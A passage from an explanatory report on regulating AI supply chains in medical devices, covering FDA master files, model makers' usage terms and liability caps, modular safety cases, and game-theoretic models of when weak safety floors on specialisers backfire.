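- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients
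- its safeguards
- the maker's commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available.

No maker of a large general-purpose model appears to have announced a voluntary file with the FDA. Some may have filed in confidence, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and has asked what would make such a file useful.

The reluctance is understandable, because medical devices are a small part of a model maker's business, as they were for the companies that sold polyester yarn to implant makers. A file listing a model's failures in health care could also help a patient's lawyer show what the model maker knew. But one file could serve hundreds of device companies, and having one might help a model maker win them as customers.

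However good the master file is, the triage firm must still show that its own device is safe, and the FDA's use of the file would not amount to approval of the model. Suppose the file shows that the model misses a fever mentioned in the last line of a note. The FDA's reviewer would know this, but the firm, which designs the form nurses fill in, might not. The reviewer could ask the firm for tests on long notes without giving the reason, which would help with that one application but is a poor way to warn a company about a fault. The model's maker should also tell the firm about known failures, leaving the master file for information that really is secret, such as the sources of the training data.

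### What model makers' terms allow

Contracts settle much of what the law leaves open. The comparison here uses terms from 2024 and 2025, but makers revise them often, so current terms may differ.

| Terms | Medical use | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | Allowed with conditions | Involve a licensed professional in tailored medical advice, and have a person review high-stakes medical decisions |
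| Anthropic's usage policy, September 2025 | Allowed with conditions | Where output reaches consumers, have a qualified professional review it and disclose the use of AI |
| Google's Gemini API terms, 2025 | No clinical practice, medical advice or uses that need a device regulator's approval | Keep the model out of such products |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence and use policy, July 2024 | No unlicensed practice of medicine | Tell users about the system's known dangers |

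The triage firm could probably build its product under three of these four sets of terms. A nurse reviews every ranking, which should satisfy OpenAI's terms. Anthropic's conditions cover output that reaches consumers, so they may not apply to a product that only hospital staff see. Llama's policy is aimed at people who practise medicine without a licence. Google's terms would rule the product out because the firm had correctly treated it as a medical device.

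These conditions make the customer responsible for arranging the human review, disclosing the use of AI, and warning users. None of the policies sets a standard for the review, so a hospital where nurses accept every ranking in two seconds could comply as fully as one where they think about each patient.

Notice of changes also varied. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, far less than OpenAI promised. In the example above, the firm would have spent all 60 days testing.

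The financial terms give the firm little protection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms broadly limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringed intellectual property, but not against claims by injured patients. If the firm paid €12,000 a year for the model and owed a patient €2 million, it could normally recover at most €12,000 under the contract. Under Llama's licence, Meta supplied the model "as is", disclaimed liability, and required the user to cover Meta's losses if third parties sued over the user's product.

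A contract between two companies can't take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. DuPont won because of the component parts doctrine, not its disclaimer. The EU's new product liability law expressly bars contract terms from limiting a patient's claim. Courts in many US states also refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, even between businesses.

Regulatory duties are equally hard to shift. Under the EU AI Act, a model maker that bans medical use still owes the device firm standard documentation and, on a literal reading of the Act, a written agreement. In the United States, the device firm can't transfer its own duties to the model maker. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA said that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even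 when another company supplies the model.

The firm can still try to get some help through its contract. Hall Render advises device companies to review their contracts for audit rights, notice of updates, control over versions, help after an incident, and a fallback if the service stops. A hospital group with a large budget might get most of these. A twelve-person firm can usually choose a fixed version of a model, and perhaps keep a second maker's model tested and ready, but it is unlikely to get audit rights.

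### Joining a general safety argument to a specific one

Makers and specialisers could also divide the work of showing that a product is safe. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, propose doing this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Engineers in fields such as aviation already use safety cases.

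Their version is divided into modules. One covers the general-purpose model, with evidence from the maker's tests and attempts to break its safeguards. Another covers the model as adapted for a specific purpose, including any documents connected to it. A third covers the whole system, including human supervision and backup measures. The level above these modules is an ethical argument about whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

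For the triage product, the maker might show that a named version of the model invents a vital sign in fewer than one in 1,000 notes. The firm would rely on that figure when arguing that its tuned model ranks adults correctly. The hospital would help show that nurses catch most of the remaining errors. If another firm used the same model to summarise patient records, it could reuse the maker's module and write only its own.

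The modules fit together only if the maker's evidence covers faults that matter in a hospital, and much of it currently doesn't. McDermid and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, largely without considering how a customer will use the model. A model could therefore pass tests for those dangers and still fail at clinical tasks such as noticing a patient's fever.

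To link the modules, McDermid and colleagues suggest lists of general ways that models go wrong, which each specialiser would interpret for its own product. Chemical engineers do something similar in a hazard and operability study, using prompts such as "omission" and "commission". In triage, an omission might be a fever that the model leaves out, and a commission an oxygen reading that it invents. McDermid and colleagues present the approach as a subject for research, not a finished method.

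Even relevant evidence from the maker may not apply to the firm's product. Carmakers have a standard for assessing a part before anyone knows which car it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in several other arrangements, and analysing all of these was more complicated than analysing one car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. The maker's figure of one in 1,000 might come from neat, typed notes, and the rate could be far higher for the abbreviations in the city hospital's records. The maker would therefore have to state the conditions behind each claim, and the firm would have to check that its product met them. Fine-tuning would also mean repeating the maker's tests, because the figure describes the model before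 it was fine-tuned.

A shared weakness can also undermine the argument without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm adds a second model to check the first, and each misses one emergency in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same emergency only once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if both came from the same base model, the second might miss half of the emergencies the first missed. Both would then miss one emergency in 200 (0.01 × 0.5), which is 50 times as often. Models from different makers can have the same problem if they were trained on similar data. The firm can measure how often the two fail together, but it may not know why, since it can't see either maker's training data.

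Finally, the combined safety case may not stay valid for long. Engineers traditionally write a safety case around a decision to put a system into use, and examine later updates less closely. When a maker replaces its model, every customer's safety case loses its basis at the same time. McDermid and colleagues think that assessing the effects of such changes by hand is unworkable at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI, and that software will have to do much of it. The maker could at least rerun its own tests on each new version and tell customers which claims no longer hold. The triage firm would then know which of its own tests to repeat first.

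## An economic model of regulating one side or both

US device law regulates the company that sells the finished product and requires almost nothing of its suppliers, but this may still change what the suppliers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this problem mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They found that a weak safety standard for only the company that adapts the AI can leave the product less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards for both that company and the original developer can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits.

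In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer explains the first result with a comparison to restaurants. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing the restaurants would have to catch any bad fish.

### How the game works

The economic model is a game in which each company does whatever earns it the most, knowing how the other will respond. First the regulator announces any minimum safety levels, called floors, and the companies agree how to split the revenue. The maker then brings its AI model to safety level b0, and the specialiser raises that level to b1 and sells the product. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

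Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue r, and the maker receives a share s of it. The cost of safety rises with the square of what a company contributes, so contributing twice as much costs four times as much. The two payoffs are:

- maker: s × r × b1 − c0 × b0²
- specialiser: (1 − s) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

Here c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety is for each company. The paper's worked examples set r, c0 and c1 to 1. With these values and an equal split of revenue, the maker gains b1/2 − b0² and the specialiser gains b1/2 − (b1 − b0)². The units are arbitrary, so the results are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

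Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the specialiser's. At the margin, safety earns the specialiser 0.5 in revenue per unit and costs it twice the amount it has already added. The two are equal when it has added 0.25, so it adds 0.25 whatever the maker has done. The maker can therefore expect its whole contribution to carry through to the finished product, and by the same calculation it chooses b0 = 0.25. The product's safety level is then 0.5. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and gains 0.1875.

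In general, the maker contributes s × r / (2 × c0) and the specialiser adds (1 − s) × r / (2 × c1).

### A weak floor on the specialiser

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialiser to bring the product to at least 0.49, just below the 0.5 it had already reached.

But if the maker contributes nothing, the specialiser must supply the whole 0.49 itself. It receives 0.245 and spends 0.2401, so it gains 0.0049, slightly more than the zero it would get by walking away. The maker receives 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its earlier 0.1875, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.49.

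A drop of 0.01 is small, but lower floors can reduce safety more. A maker that contributes nothing gains half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by 24%. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the maker would lose too much revenue by cutting back.

These figures assume that the companies still split the revenue equally. In the paper's proof, they instead choose the split that maximises their combined gain once the floor is in place. The maker then takes almost 88% of the revenue, contributes 0.245 and gains about 0.37, while the specialiser only breaks even. Safety is again 0.49.

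Laufer and colleagues' first theorem proves this result for every game of this form in which both companies get some of the revenue. In each one, some floor for the specialiser, below the level the companies would have reached without it, makes the product less safe. If the floor is only just below that level, the maker loses very little revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, and saves much more by leaving work to the specialiser. The range of harmful floors is wider when the maker gets a larger share of the revenue.

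The theorem applies only to weak floors, which Laufer's article defines as those at or below the level the companies would have reached without regulation. A stricter floor can't have this effect as long as the companies comply and stay in business. In the example, a floor of 1 on the specialiser alone would double the product's safety. But the maker would contribute only about 0.29, just enough to stop the specialiser from walking away, and would keep all the profit.

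### Floors on both companies

If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the maker and 1 from the finished product, each company contributes 0.5, receives 0.5 and spends 0.25. Safety doubles, and each company's gain rises by a third, to 0.25.

The companies couldn't reach this result with a promise, because the specialiser moves last. Once the maker had contributed 0.5, the specialiser would gain 0.3125 by adding 0.25, but only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The maker would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never agreed, so it would foresee this and refuse. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem, because each can invest knowing that the other must invest too. Economists call such a rule a commitment device.

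The second theorem is that suitable floors exist for any split that gives both companies some revenue. The regulator asks the maker to contribute slightly more safety than it otherwise would, and asks the specialiser to add slightly more too. Without a rule, each company stops when a little more safety would cost it as much as it would earn. Going slightly further therefore costs a company almost nothing overall, while the other company's extra work brings it revenue at no cost to itself. For example, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 would raise each company's gain from 0.1875 to 0.1924.

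| Rule | Maker contributes | Safety of the product | Maker gains | Specialiser gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialiser | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialiser | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the maker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Safety floors for both companies are not enough if the maker's is very low. With floors of 0.05 for the maker and 0.49 for the product, the maker would still rather do the minimum, and safety would still fall to 0.49. This matters for the EU AI Act, which requires most model makers to document their models but doesn't require the models to reach any particular level of safety.

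In principle, a contract could replace the regulator. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Laufer and colleagues note that sharing revenue in fixed proportions is not the best contract, and they leave other kinds to future work. A contract that specified each company's safety work would solve the problem if a court could tell whether each had done it. But a twelve-person triage firm that can't see how the maker trains its model would find it difficult to show a court whether the maker had done its part.

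### How well the assumptions fit a triage product

The model assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product, but a hospital may not be able to tell which of two triage products is safer. If buyers therefore pay less for safety, a rule that backfires by reducing safety is less of a worry. If each unit of safety brought in 0.2 instead of 1, the companies would reach a safety level of only 0.1 without a rule, and no floor above that level could reduce safety. If buyers paid nothing for safety, the companies would provide none without a rule, so a rule could not reduce it.

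Regulators can also help buyers compare products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* studies a different model, with one maker and two competing specialisers. In that model, policies that strengthened competition over quality always left consumers better off but reduced the specialisers' profits.

A more doubtful assumption is that safety is a single quantity, so that the specialiser can make up for anything the maker leaves undone. The triage firm can add children's notes to its own training data, but it can't repair a hosted model that invents oxygen readings. Suppose the product were only as safe as the weaker of the two contributions. If the maker contributed nothing, the specialiser couldn't meet the floor however much it spent, the product would never go on sale, and neither company would earn anything from it. The maker would then have a good reason to keep investing, provided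 the regulator's test could detect faults in its model. Regulation is therefore most likely to backfire when it covers work that either company could do, such as testing whether the model recognises common emergencies.

In the economic model, the specialiser also can't make the product less safe than the AI model it started with. Experiments have found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, as the June version acknowledges in a footnote. The economic model is therefore probably too favourable to rules for makers alone. In it, a safety floor of 0.5 for the maker guarantees product safety of at least 0.5, but a real specialiser that damaged the safeguards could end up well below that.

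The model assumes penalties strict enough that everyone complies. Suppose instead that the maker contributes nothing because it expects the specialiser to reach 0.49, but the specialiser ignores the rule. The specialiser would add its usual 0.25 and gain 0.0625, compared with 0.0049 if it complied, and the product would be half as safe as before the rule. This is a realistic worry, because few chemical users wrote their own safety reports when they worked outside their suppliers' conditions. However, a maker that expected the specialiser to cheat would keep investing, so the worst result occurs only if the maker wrongly expects the specialiser to comply.

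The model leaves out patients, so the second theorem's claim that everyone gains covers only the two companies. Suppose each unit of safety is also worth 0.5 to patients, who have no way to pay for it. The best level of safety for the companies and patients together would be 1.5, with each company contributing 0.75. Each company would then gain 0.1875, the same as with no rule. If each unit were worth 1 to patients, the best level would be 2, and the companies would only break even. A regulator acting for patients should therefore set higher floors than the companies would choose for themselves.

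The worked example has one specialiser, whereas a real maker may have thousands. The paper also gives an example with one maker and three specialisers, where a floor of 1.2 for all three lowered safety in two of their markets. But laws on high-risk uses cover only some of a maker's customers. If nine customers out of ten face no floor, a maker that neglects safety loses revenue from all nine. A maker would be more tempted to neglect safety in a version of the model sold only to medical companies, since every buyer would have to meet the same kind of standard.

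Calabresi's idea is to give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The model adds that even if the triage firm can do a test for less than the maker, requiring the firm to do it may lead the maker to stop related work of its own.

### Adding performance to the model

Companies also spend money on improving their products' performance, so Laufer and colleagues added performance to the game. They solved 49,686 versions by computer, varying the two floors and the split of revenue. In these versions, buyers valued safety and performance equally, and spending on one didn't affect the cost of the other.

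The harmful rules were again those that fell mainly on the specialiser and were set just below the unregulated safety level of 0.5. Rules that benefited both companies required roughly equal contributions from them. The highest combined profit came from the same floors as in the simpler game, 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the product.

In further simulations, work on either safety or performance changed the cost of the other. If improving safety makes performance harder to improve, a company saves money by concentrating on one of them. With a safety floor on the specialiser alone, the maker worked only on performance and left all the safety work to the specialiser. With a floor on the maker alone and a strong enough conflict between safety and performance, they swapped roles. When work on one made the other cheaper and both companies faced floors, both exceeded them.

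The June version tests 105,651 pairs of floors, with revenue split equally. It reports that backfiring can happen when only the specialiser or both companies face a floor, but not when only the maker does. It also proves that backfiring is possible in a broad class of games with quadratic costs, including some in which safety and performance conflict, but not too strongly.

All these simulations use the same equations. They show that the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of parameter values, but they provide no evidence about how real companies behave.

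### Earlier and later models

The 2025 paper builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), whose model had no regulator and treated performance as the technology's only quality. In that model, the maker and the specialiser bargained over how to split the revenue before they invested. In one example, they agreed that the maker would get 80%. The maker brought the technology to a performance level of 21, and the specialiser raised it to 25. The revenue was 25, of which the maker received 20 and the specialiser 5.

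The earlier paper found that potential specialisers fall into three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers do neither. Even a specialiser with much higher costs than the maker can get a share of the revenue, because it can threaten to walk away and leave the maker without that market. The later paper shows how a rule can weaken this position, since the maker can leave the specialiser with so much safety work that it barely makes a profit.

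Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) modelled the same two kinds of company in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* to study legal exemptions for open-source models. They examined how the definition of "open source" and the penalties for not meeting it would affect makers' decisions to release models and specialisers' efforts to fine-tune them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) most directly challenges the backfiring result. Its model has one maker and several competing specialisers. The maker invests in safety first and then bargains with each specialiser over its fee. The specialisers decide how much safety training to add, and they bear the cost of accidents.

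In this model, weak minimum standards for specialisers have no effect, and stricter ones never reduce anyone's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper's results to that paper's simple cost formula and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining.

Much of the difference comes from how a specialiser responds when the maker does less. In the 2025 model, the specialiser adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a cut by the maker lowers the safety of the product unless a rule makes the specialiser fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, each extra piece of training data costs the same, and the specialiser keeps adding data until it reaches a target. If the target is 100, the specialiser adds 70 when the maker supplies 30, and 100 when the maker supplies nothing. A floor of 90 on the total changes nothing, because the specialiser would reach 100 anyway.

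A triage firm with a fixed safety budget would behave more like the specialiser in the 2025 model, while one that keeps testing until its doctors are satisfied would behave more like the specialiser in Tsoy's model. The maker in Tsoy's model also has less to gain from cutting back on safety, because it negotiates its fee afterwards and a less safe model is worth less to its customers.

Tsoy still finds a reason to regulate makers. A maker's safety work benefits every specialiser, but the maker receives only part of that benefit in fees, so it may invest too little. The specialisers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't achieve this by negotiating separately. A moderate minimum safety standard for the maker can raise the whole industry's profits, although too strict a standard could drive the maker out of the market.

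Tsoy also finds that if a regulator divides an existing liability between the maker and the specialisers without increasing the total, safety and profits don't change, because the maker charges higher fees to cover its share. This assumes that everyone can pay what they owe. The triage firm has only €300,000, so a patient with a €2 million claim couldn't recover the full amount unless the maker was liable too.

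Tsoy's model assumes that enforcement is perfect, that specialisers are similar, and that adopting AI doesn't give one specialiser enough of an advantage to drive its competitors out of business. It also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on real companies. Laufer writes that the 2025 model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether regulators should use liability, audits or taxes. A test would have to compare makers' safety work before and after a rule for specialisers took effect. The EU's duties for listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027, which might make such a test possible. But the EU already regulates model makers, and researchers would need makers to disclose how much safety work they do for customers in regulated markets.
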